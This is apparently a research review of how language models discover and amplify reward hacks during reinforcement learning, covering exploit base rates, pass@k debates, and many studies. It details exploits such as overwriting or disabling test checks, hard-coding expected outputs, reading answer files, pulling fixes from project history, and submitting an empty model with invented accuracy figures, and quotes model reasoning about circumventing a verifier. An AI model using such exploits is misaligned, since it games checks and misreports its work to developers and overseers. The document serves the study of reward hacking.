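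We don't know whether those six models never wrote a hack or wrote a few that training failed to amplify. A run produced about 160,000 rollouts, so a hack with a base rate of one in 50,000 would have had about a 96% chance of appearing at least once. The paper describes the initial rates only as nearly zero, which fits either explanation. Honest progress may also have helped prevent hacking, since a model that is getting better at the puzzles has less to gain from a hack. The two models that did learn to hack began doing so as their honest performance levelled off.

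The supervised stage changed the outcome for several of the models that had not learned to hack. Its example answers came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes disabled the check when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept every answer that passed the check, as developers commonly do when filtering synthetic data, so hacks made up 1.2% of the examples. The models still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began, but some were exploiting the loophole within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the one that ended at 96%.

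The hacks in the examples caused the later hacking. When the researchers removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. By the earlier calculation, an ideal learner copies a behaviour at the rate it appears in the data, so examples with 1.2% hacks could raise the base rate to around 1% at most. A rate that low would be easy to miss in a check of the fine-tuned model, but it is well within the range in which the use of Prime Intellect's words rose sharply in under 50 steps.

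Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples, using three models with 3 billion parameters. This is a cleaner test of rarity than comparing different words, because the exploit and the model stay the same. Hacking began earlier when hacks made up 10% or 20% of the examples than when they made up 5%. In Llama-3.2-3B the share affected only the timing, and all three versions ended up hacking about 80% of the time. In Qwen2.5-3B the 5% version levelled off at about 19%, while the others reached roughly 45% to 52%. The growth laws predict a difference in timing but not a lasting one in the final rate. The runs may have been too short for the slower version to catch up, or honest solutions may have already earned most of the available reward.

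Some models did not readily learn to hack, even after exposure to hacks. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout its run on the original data, which contained 1.2% hacks, while the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B remained below 20%. The researchers suspect differences in earlier training but did not isolate the cause.

Hacking also spread beyond the puzzles. The researchers gave three of the trained models exercises from HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, and showed them a few of the tests. Another language model judged whether each program that passed those tests was a hack. The share of hacks rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after the supervised stage and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. The judge's agreement with human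 labels was moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change.

The supervised examples had taught the models to disable the check on the puzzles, but on HumanEval the models generally copied expected values from the visible tests. Training on one loophole had therefore raised the base rate of a different exploit. A developer who measures an exploit's base rate in the original model may underestimate how often the exploit will occur if the model is first trained in other faulty environments.

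### From one in a thousand to one in a million

When an exploit's base rate is between about 0.1% and 10%, a lower rate delays the exploit but does little by itself to prevent it. Overwriting the tests started at 0.09% and became dominant in under 100 steps, and "Tuesday" rose from an estimated 0.16% to nearly 50%. Halving the base rate may delay an exploit by a few steps or a few dozen. Other factors matter as much in this range, including the order of the problems, how often honest attempts succeed, and whether the exploit works on many problems. Models also don't always learn the exploit, and some in Countdown-Code did not. Published demonstrations probably overstate how easily hacking emerges, since researchers who want to study it look for environments where it happens. EleutherAI, for example, found it harder to produce hacking than it expected.

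Below this range, learning depends more on chance. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on a puzzle game in which they knew exactly how likely the right action was. When that action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the number of groups in which the action could be expected to win, calculated before training. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning the action.

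In the experiment with overwritten tests, 200 steps give 3,200 groups of 16 programs, and at a base rate of 0.09% about 46 of them would contain a hack. That is somewhat above the threshold of 35, and hacking did take over. This agreement is only limited evidence, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used models of at most 85 million parameters and found that the threshold changes with the learning rate and the training method. If the estimated base rate is right, Prime Intellect's run for "Tuesday" had at most about 20 winning groups, which is below the threshold, and the word still spread.

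If an exploit appears in one in a million answers, 200 steps of the overwritten-tests experiment would be expected to contain 0.05 winning groups, and even DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers only about five. These counts are so low that the exact threshold hardly matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives some direct evidence that learning fails when the starting probability is very low. Its experiments used fine-tuning to raise or lower the probability of a target phrase before reinforcement learning, and models that started with almost no chance of producing the phrase never learned it.

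None of the four main studies reports a training run that started from a measured base rate anywhere near one in a million. Measuring such a rate is feasible for a small model, since Deng and colleagues sampled about a million programs from theirs before training. Training for long enough is harder. At that rate, the overwritten-tests experiment would need about 137,000 steps to reach 35 expected winning groups. Wong and colleagues needed about three hours for 200 steps on four high-end chips, so a run of that length would take roughly 12 weeks.

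## Whether training can reach behaviour the starting model does not produce

One objection, which doesn't depend on simplicity, is that reinforcement learning can amplify only what the policy samples, and a one-in-a-million exploit is rarely sampled. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that a model that fails every attempt doesn't change at all. On this view, training makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, and won't find a loophole that the starting model couldn't, however much reward the loophole offers.

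Researchers have tested this view many times, but nearly always by counting correct answers rather than exploits.

### How pass@k measures support

A language model can in principle write any finite program, because the softmax function gives every token a positive probability, unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore use a practical test. They sample a fixed number of answers to a question and check whether at least one is correct. A model's support, then, is the set of behaviours it produces often enough to appear within a given number of samples.

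The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same as the chance of finding an exploit with base rate p in k rollouts. The expected benchmark score is the average of these chances over all the problems.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time before training, and afterwards solves 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 60%, but its pass@64 has fallen from 99.9% to 60%.

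### Do trained models solve new problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better on the first attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. They acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution at an astronomically large k, so the result matters only because it holds at realistic values such as 128 or 1,024. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend what a model could solve.

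*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a small example in which training fixed 29 school maths problems that a model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

Wu and colleagues compared which individual questions models solved before and after training, using up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. They included models from ProRL, a project that trained a small model for unusually long and whose developers had reported new reasoning abilities. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 that the starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some questions that a model rarely solves will change from solved to unsolved, or the reverse, by chance, but chance alone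 would not produce so many more losses than gains. On one set of difficult graph-colouring puzzles, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, yet both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, since a model that attempts a maths problem a thousand times may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt only if another language model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. By this measure, the trained model outperformed the starting model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read some of the solutions themselves. Of 25 very hard school problems that a starting model had solved, 24 had at least one properly reasoned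 solution. They also point out that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Lucky guesses therefore probably explain part of the pattern in mathematics, but not all of it.

Other studies have found gains in coverage. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that a model trained on competitive programming still outperformed its fine-tuned starting model at pass@256. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when the researchers applied it directly to a partly pretrained model, but lowered pass@32 when they first fine-tuned the model on examples. Wu and colleagues found three puzzle types on which ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts they show.

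Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes with a single trained model. Training on mathematics usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024 on other mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the starting model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They argue that a model has a stock of strategies, and that rewarding a strategy on some problems makes it more common on others. On this account, the model becomes able to solve some problems that need a favoured strategy and stops solving some that need a neglected one, and neither change requires a new strategy.

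The paper also reports that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that the strategies were new, because a strategy that the starting model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 samples.

The difference between a model before and after training may lie in a small number of token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a starting model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. Training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and these substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of that gain. Making the starting model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Sharpening the starting model's own token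 probabilities brought no consistent gain on these problems. So training had taught the model to make certain choices that it had not ranked first, after which it could write most of the solution as before.

### From correct answers to exploits

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their results offer limited reassurance about exploits. The starting model's support at k = 1,024 includes many behaviours that it shows about once in a thousand attempts, and they conclude that training makes such behaviours reliable. The overwritten tests had a base rate of 0.09%, and an exploit that common has a 60% chance of appearing in 1,024 samples. By this standard, a model that learns to overwrite its tests has learned nothing new. Their results would rule out only exploits too rare to appear in a training run, which may involve millions of rollouts.

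Exploits tend to be rare because models seldom attempt them, whereas a starting model may fail a competition problem because it can't carry out the reasoning. Almost any model that can program can write a function that always reports success. If a few tokens can account for most of the difference between a model that is weak at mathematics and one that is strong, a few tokens could also separate an honest program from a hack.

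The disagreement about lucky answers matters less here, because the grader pays for a passing program whatever the reason it passed. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning if correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. With very large groups, the average advantage of an answer with correct reasoning is

(1 − c)(α − β) / σ

where c is the share of answers with correct reasoning, α and β are the success rates with correct and faulty reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The same algebra works for any division of the answers into two kinds. If we divide programs into hacks that always pass and all other programs, α is 1 and β is lower on any exercise the model sometimes fails, so GRPO favours the hacks.

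The narrowing of support offers some protection against exploits. Cheng and colleagues found that the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. A policy that settles early on honest solutions will try fewer unusual programs later, so it is less likely to discover an exploit. If it finds the exploit early, the same narrowing will make it try fewer honest solutions.

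### EleutherAI's failed attempts to produce hacking

A model can fail to learn an exploit that is well within its abilities. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems around its 26 types of exploit and scored every program with both a faulty grader and a secure one. The problem descriptions contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that a model could in principle use to work out the exploit.

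The researchers mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried single attempts and repeated attempts with feedback, and varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. Only telling the models to look for hacks produced high rates of hacking, and the researchers considered that too unlike ordinary training to be useful. In one run, the gap between the two graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the faulty grader had missed.

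The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

This comparison fits their suspicion that Qwen 3 models that learn to hack on one problem don't readily do so on others, although it used a larger Qwen model than the failed runs did. The smaller Qwen3-4B may have learned to overwrite its tests so quickly because that exploit worked on every problem. Predictions of what training will find should be based on the range of outputs the model produces under the training prompt, which a test that asks the model to hack can greatly overstate.

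### Known loopholes and repeated sampling

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared training against repeated sampling as ways to find exploits. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated systems of rules. Thirty-two of these come from real regulations with loopholes that authorities or companies later closed, such as airline rules that let travellers save money by skipping the last leg of a flight. The researchers removed the later amendments and asked a model to write high-scoring strategies, without telling it to look for loopholes. A second language model simulated what each strategy would achieve. After each round of training, the system added rules against the exploits that had succeeded, so the model being trained had to find others.

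The table shows recall, the percentage of known loopholes that at least one strategy exploited. Both methods used the same number of rollouts.

| Rules | Reinforcement learning | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Real regulations | 61.25% | 53.75% |
| Invented regulations with planted loopholes | 51.95% | 44.15% |
| The same loopholes in fictional worlds | 52.10% | 60.60% |

The starting model could probably already produce most of the real loopholes that training found. If training found every loophole that repeated sampling did, only about an eighth of the loopholes it found were new, though the overlap may have been smaller. In the fictional worlds, repeated sampling found more loopholes than training did. The real loopholes were all publicly documented, so the starting model's pretraining data may also have included them.

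Recall doesn't measure how often a policy uses a loophole or how much the policy gains from it. In a social-media example, repeatedly prompting an untrained model produced a best strategy that scored 720, while reinforcement learning reached about 25 times that score. The prompted model also received the new rules after each round, but its recall on the real regulations was only 42.81%. Updating the model's parameters therefore seems to have helped the search continue after the first loopholes closed.

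Liu and colleagues also tried to suppress the search in three of the environments. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3 worked best, but it reduced average recall only from 0.70 to 0.57. A lower temperature should help if discovery depends on the variety of the samples. The rest of the evidence has the usual limits of simulation. One is that a language model judged whether a strategy matched a known loophole, though it agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

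### Four unlikely steps

Pass@k describes a model at one moment, but a policy's support changes with every update. Behaviour that is too rare to sample in practice at the start can become common enough to sample if training first rewards something that leads to it.

Suppose an exploit has four steps. The program must find the file that stores the expected outputs, open it for writing, replace its contents, and make the grader reload it. Each step has a probability of 0.01 once the earlier ones are in place. The starting model completes all four with probability

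0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^−8

or once in 100 million rollouts. Now suppose the grader gives some reward for each completed step. The first step appears about once in 100 rollouts, so training can soon make it common. Nearly every rollout then reaches the point where the second step has a probability of 0.01, and so on. The last row of the table uses the earlier calculation in which each sighting raises a behaviour's probability by 10%.

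| | Reward only at the end | Reward for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the next reward per rollout | 10^−8 | 0.01 |
| Average wait for it | 100 million rollouts | 100 rollouts |
| Rollouts until the whole exploit is common | about 1.1 billion | about 4,400 |

With 256 rollouts per training step, this takes 4.3 million training steps if the policy has to get every part right at once, but 17 if it can learn one part at a time. The gap is so large because the probabilities of the parts multiply in the first case, while in the second only the waiting times add up.

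Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a general version for a simplified language model. If an answer has N tokens with k options for each, learning an answer outside the starting model's support can take on the order of k^N graded attempts when only the final answer earns reward. With feedback after every token, the number of attempts grows at worst in proportion to N × k. For k = 100 and N = 4, ignoring constants, this reduces the number from 100 million to 400.

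A model that can perform each step of a task may still fail to learn the whole task through reinforcement learning. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on digit strings, which they then performed almost perfectly. None of them solved any of 150 test problems that combined the operations, even with 64 attempts each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions, two of the models still solved nothing. A few early successes were enough for the third, Gemma-3-1B, which averaged 48%. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those once, its base rate was about 1 in 21,000, roughly a twentieth of the rate for the overwritten tests.

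Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial reward to teach Qwen3-4B to solve a family of puzzles that it had never solved in 128 attempts. Each puzzle required a program in an invented language. Rewarding only programs that passed every test taught the model nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then used this partial reward as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. The long delay and sudden rise resemble the growth curve of a rare behaviour under the plain policy gradient. On a harder family of puzzles, the same warm-up never produced a complete solution.

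Partial reward helps only if it leads towards the full behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes an experiment on one competition problem with rewards for five parts of the solution. A model that began at about 4% accuracy reached 92% with these rewards and 10% without them. The researchers had designed the rewards around the known solution, which is rarely possible. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), the partial reward was the share of tests passed on ordinary programming tasks. It sped up early learning, but the resulting model and one trained with all-or-nothing rewards had the same outcome on 97% of the tasks, so partial reward let the model solve few additional problems.

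A grader can accidentally reward the individual steps of some exploits but not others. If it rewards the share of tests passed, a program gains reward for each expected output it hard-codes, so a policy can build up a long list of them one entry at a time. The overwritten tests also let the policy practise half of the hack in legitimate programs, but neither half of EleutherAI's two-step exploit is rewarded on its own.

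### From easier exploits to harder ones

A simpler exploit can serve as a step towards a harder one even when the two occur in different tasks. Some evidence for this comes from honest tasks. *h1* (2025) describes a model that trained on gradually longer chains of school maths problems and then outperformed its starting model on still longer chains, even at pass@128.

The easier task has to exercise a skill that the harder one needs. When Sun and colleagues replaced their warm-up with other puzzles, the model nearly mastered the target family after practising on colour-pattern matching, but not after equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers. The target family also required finding patterns.

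Two results suggest that the same can happen with exploits. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly sophisticated loopholes, and some of the models later tampered directly with their own reward. Liu and colleagues showed that a policy trained only on real regulations later found more of the planted loopholes in the invented and fictional rules than policies trained on those rules directly. The best version led by more than 15 percentage points, although selecting it after the fact probably inflates the lead. If a designer closes only the difficult loopholes, the policy may therefore still learn from the easier ones how to look for loopholes.

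### Exploits described in training text

A model can also acquire an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. It may copy examples, as the Countdown-Code models did, but descriptions alone can have an effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments at Anthropic that trained models on two sets of invented documents about Claude, the company's AI model, without demonstrating a hack in either. One set described Claude as always exploiting its reward when it can, and the other described it as never doing so.

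The researchers then gave the models simple Python problems along with the grading code, which included comments pointing out that a program could overwrite the test function. A version of Claude Haiku trained on neither set of texts tried to do so in 0.02% of cases. The version trained on texts about a hacking Claude tried in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%, while the version trained on texts about an honest Claude tried in 0.01% and never succeeded. In the LeetCode experiment, overwriting the tests also started at a rate of 0.09% and became dominant in under 100 steps. The tasks and models differ, so the match shows only that training on text can move a base rate within a range that matters for reinforcement learning.

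The hacking documents totalled about 150 million tokens, all placed at the end of pretraining, so they were far more concentrated than such material would normally be. Realistic further training brought attempts to overwrite tests back to zero or near zero. However, a low rate after such training did not mean the documents had lost all influence. In a follow-up, the researchers gave models supervised training until they showed little sign of reasoning about reward, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. All the models hacked more, and those trained on documents about a hacking Claude reasoned about maximising reward substantially more often than the others.

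## Search by chance and search by reasoning

A policy can write an exploit by accident while attempting something else, or it can work out from the task that the exploit would pass. The discovery formula applies to both cases because it depends only on p, the chance that a rollout contains the exploit. But reasoning can make p large for an exploit that unguided trial and error would almost never produce.

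Take the four-step exploit from the previous section. When each step had a probability of 0.01, the starting model completed all four once in 100 million rollouts. Suppose instead that the model's written reasoning arrives at the idea of changing the stored answers in 1% of rollouts, and that a model with this plan manages each step 90% of the time. The probability is then

0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0066

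or about once in 152 rollouts. A training step of 256 rollouts would contain 1.7 such exploits on average. The plan makes the four steps occur together, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives a figure more than half a million times too low.

We can split any base rate into these two routes:

base rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the share of rollouts in which the model reasons about how to satisfy the grader without doing the task, a is the chance that such a rollout produces a working exploit, and b is the chance that any other rollout does. A count of exploits in ordinary samples includes exploits found by either route, but an estimate that leaves out reasoning measures only b.

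Even b is far higher than random typing would give. A random string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10^100 chance of matching a given program, whereas a pretrained model already assigns higher probability to text that looks like working code.

### Exploits without a plan

EleutherAI observed both routes in GPT-OSS-20B, in the fine-tuning experiment that produced the rate estimates discussed earlier. The researchers trained the model on examples of some types of exploit and tested it on ten others. The test problems again included hints about their exploits. At several checkpoints, the researchers searched the model's reasoning for each successful exploit for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

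| Checkpoint | Exploit rate in direct samples | Exploits with no such word in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30% | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 15 | 0.45% | 35 of 56 (62.5%) |
| 44 | 6.6% | 32 of 192 (16.7%) |

Four cases are too few to show much, but the drop from 62.5% to 16.7% is too large to be explained by chance. The words also appeared earlier in the reasoning as training went on. The median position of the first one moved from 74% of the way through at checkpoint 15 to 41% at checkpoint 44. EleutherAI says the early exploits look accidental and the later ones deliberate. A word search is a crude test, though, because a model can reason about a grader's weakness without using any of these words.

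In three of the four types of exploit that appeared latest, the program had to find the expected answers inside the running grader. In the fourth, it only had to supply a validation function that always reports success. Like replacing check_solution, this takes little code but is unusual in ordinary programs, which may be why it appeared no earlier than the longer exploits.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the researchers supplied the exploits and no grader rewarded the model for finding one. The shift towards deliberate exploits may therefore reflect imitation of the examples. We can't infer from the experiment whether reinforcement learning follows the same order, or how many rollouts it would need.

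One reason to expect a similar shift in reinforcement learning is that the update strengthens the reasoning in a rewarded rollout along with the program. An accidental exploit therefore strengthens ordinary reasoning, while a planned one strengthens reasoning about the grader. If planning earns reward more often, r should grow, by the same algebra Wen and colleagues applied to correct and faulty reasoning.

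### How importance sampling missed the accidents

The method that EleutherAI used to estimate these rates from supplied opening words is called importance sampling. It draws samples from a distribution in which the rare event is more common, then corrects for the difference. If a source q that favours exploits supplies the opening words y, and the model itself would write them with probability p(y), then

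estimated exploit rate = average of [1 for an exploit, 0 otherwise] × p(y)/q(y)

An opening that q produces a thousand times more often than the model does counts for only a thousandth of an exploit.

The method works best with openings that the model might have written itself. To get them, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS-20B on exploits without any reasoning, then let this copy reason before answering. At the first checkpoint, five words of the copy's reasoning led the original model to exploit the grader in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for openings of the same length written by Claude.

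A simplified example shows why the estimates still came out too low. Suppose the model finds an exploit by chance after ordinary reasoning in 3 of every 10,000 rollouts. Suppose it also starts with an explicit plan to cheat in 1 of every 100 million rollouts, and 30% of those plans work. If q supplies only explicit plans, the estimate is 0.3 × 10^−8, or 3 in a billion, although the true rate is 3 in 10,000. These invented numbers reproduce the gap EleutherAI measured at its first checkpoint.

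The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives every possible opening some probability. But if q produces the ordinary openings only once in a million draws, a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly contain none of them. In the rare sample that does contain one, that opening will have an enormous weight. Most estimates are therefore far too low, and an occasional one is far too high.

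At the first three checkpoints, EleutherAI's estimates were two to five orders of magnitude below the rates found by direct sampling. By checkpoint 44, the gap had shrunk to a factor of about five. This fits the account above, since most exploits by then followed explicit reasoning. Some later estimates exceeded 100%, so the method remained noisy even when exploits were common.

Errors of this size could reverse a developer's decision. In a run of 5.3 million rollouts, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, a base rate of 3 in a billion gives less than a 2% chance of any exploit, while a rate of 3 in 10,000 gives about 1,600 exploits before any amplification.

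The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Using only the first few checkpoints, the trend separated the six exploit types that later exceeded a 10% rate from ten cases that did not. But eight of those ten cases came from models trained on unrelated data, which made the task much easier than forecasting a single reinforcement learning run.

### Finding a loophole without any training

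A model can also discover an exploit through experience within one long session, while its parameters stay fixed. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added loopholes to a collection of text games so that a program could detect exactly when a model used one. They call the result Hack-Verifiable TextArena.

In one experiment, models played ten rounds of Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, and could see everything from earlier rounds. They also had access to a set of files, one of which contained the answer. Three models played 20 such series each. They often played several rounds, winning some and losing some, before first opening the file, and then almost always opened it again in later rounds. Two other models never opened it.

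Like a training update, the memory of earlier rounds made a successful behaviour more likely next time. Suppose a model has a 5% chance per round of discovering the file, and uses it in every round after that. Over ten rounds, it would hack in about 24% of them on average. A test that starts afresh each round would measure a rate of 5%.

The first discovery may still involve chance. Roth and colleagues count any reading of the answer file as a hack, and admit that a model might open files out of curiosity. They argue that curiosity is a weaker explanation for repeated hacks, and give examples of reasoning in which a model acknowledges the rules before breaking them. Some of the apparent repetition could come from pooling models that differ in how readily they hack, but that wouldn't explain why a model plays several rounds honestly and then hardly any.

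Roth and colleagues also tested five models on three games at different difficulty levels, and hacking generally increased as the games became harder. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which doesn't make the answer file easier to find by chance. This suggests that models look for alternatives when they are failing to win honestly. Forbidding hacks reduced the hacking rate but did not eliminate hacking.

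In these games, the models searched by exploring and reasoning in context. The experiments can't show where the tendency to search came from, because Roth and colleagues tested the models only after training.

### Predicting the grader before exploiting it

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026) tracks how a model's exploits changed from accidental to deliberate during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems whose grader had three loopholes. The model saw only the problem statements, not the tests or the loopholes.

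At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and what would explain any difference. Two other language models scored the answers. The model passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the grader at step 47, and for explaining an exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, which the researchers defined as hacking in at least 25% of the model's programs in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

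Some hacks appeared much earlier. In one published sequence, the model wrote a genuine sorting program at step 20. At step 40 it returned an object that compares as equal to anything, and its reasoning treated this as a valid solution. By step 80 its reasoning expressed doubt, and at step 140 it stated that the program did not sort anything but would pass the tests. The researchers found the same change when they asked the model about a fixed set of hacks. The share it defended as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as incorrect rose from 11% to 74%.

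The model never saw the grader, so it could learn what this particular grader accepted only from the rewards. Much of the search therefore happened during training, and the model developed explicit reasoning about the loopholes along the way. It may also have started with some general knowledge of how Python tests fail, because pretraining text discusses this at length. One example can't show whether the model first found each exploit by accident.

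Answers to the three questions about the grader helped predict hacking even when the current rate was low. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of programs were hacks, the average rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with the lowest scores and 37% for those with the highest. One policy can therefore be much closer to a takeover than another with a similar hacking rate, which a growth law based only on p can't capture.

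Two experiments suggest that the model had learned something more general than a few specific exploits. From about step 180, the researchers continued training copies of the model with different graders. When they closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the remaining one and reached 49% to 61% within 60 steps, depending on which was left open. In another copy, 80 steps with an accurate grader cut hacking from 40% to 3% but barely reduced the model's ability to explain the exploits. After the faulty grader returned, sustained hacking resumed in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

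The study covered only programming tasks and loopholes the researchers already knew about. Its questions may also have prompted reasoning the model wouldn't have used otherwise, since the model's answers described exploits more often than its reasoning during training did.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Outside researchers can usually test larger models only after training is finished. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution and possible shortcuts, and the prompt did not mention cheating or monitoring.

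DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Both come from the same 671-billion-parameter pretrained model, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks. The intervals treat each step of a task as a separate observation, so they may be somewhat too narrow, but not by enough to explain the difference.

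R1-Zero did at least some of its searching by reasoning during the test. In one task, it read the script that checked submissions and inferred that the script never loaded the trained model it required. It then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures, describing this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. Random sequences of commands would almost never produce such a submission. Among models that display their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with some explicit rationale.

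Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in their whole training after pretraining. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded R1-Zero for exploits, or it may have taught the model to reason at greater length, which gives it more chances to find a shortcut in each attempt. Training V3 on example answers may also have suppressed exploits that the pretrained model would have used. Testing the pretrained model would help separate these explanations, but only records from training could show whether R1-Zero was rewarded for similar exploits.

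Results from other companies also show higher exploit rates in models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, so extensive training after pretraining doesn't always produce a high rate.

Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3%, and the two Claude models' rates to 1.8% and 1.2%. None of the 13 models exploited the shortcuts less often on the harder versions. As in Roth and colleagues' games, difficulty seems to affect how often a model looks for another way to pass.

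### Shortcuts in developers' own training runs

Developers can observe when an exploit enters the training data, but they seldom publish enough to show how it got there. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported exploits from reinforcement learning on programming tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces some of the model's reasoning. In one excerpt, the model writes, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." In another, it writes that the tests only call the main function and check what it returns, so it can skip the actual work.

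In these attempts, the model found the exploit by reasoning in context, and would then have earned reward if the exploit worked. The excerpts don't show whether earlier accidental successes had already taught the model to reason this way. Because they are all examples of explicit planning, they also can't be used to estimate what share of exploits began with a plan. Rogero adds that penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it while continuing to hack. If that happens, counts of written plans would understate how often the model plans.

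Software repair tasks often come from public projects whose developers have already fixed the problem, so any programmer would think to check whether the project's history contains the answer. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that the policy began to do this later in reinforcement learning, even though the team had removed the known leaks from the training tasks. It reconnected the projects to their public sources or downloaded the history by other means. The team could not cut off network access, because honest solutions sometimes need it, so they blocked commands that combined a project's address with a download tool. In the attempts they read afterwards, the hacking had practically disappeared.

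The Qwen team attributes the new workarounds to the model's growing capability. Training clearly made them more common, but the report doesn't distinguish between two possible explanations. The model might have inferred the workarounds as it got better at using the tools, or training might have amplified commands it had occasionally issued from the start. The difference matters for prediction because a measurement before training would reveal the occasional commands but could miss a workaround that depends on skills the model hasn't learned yet.

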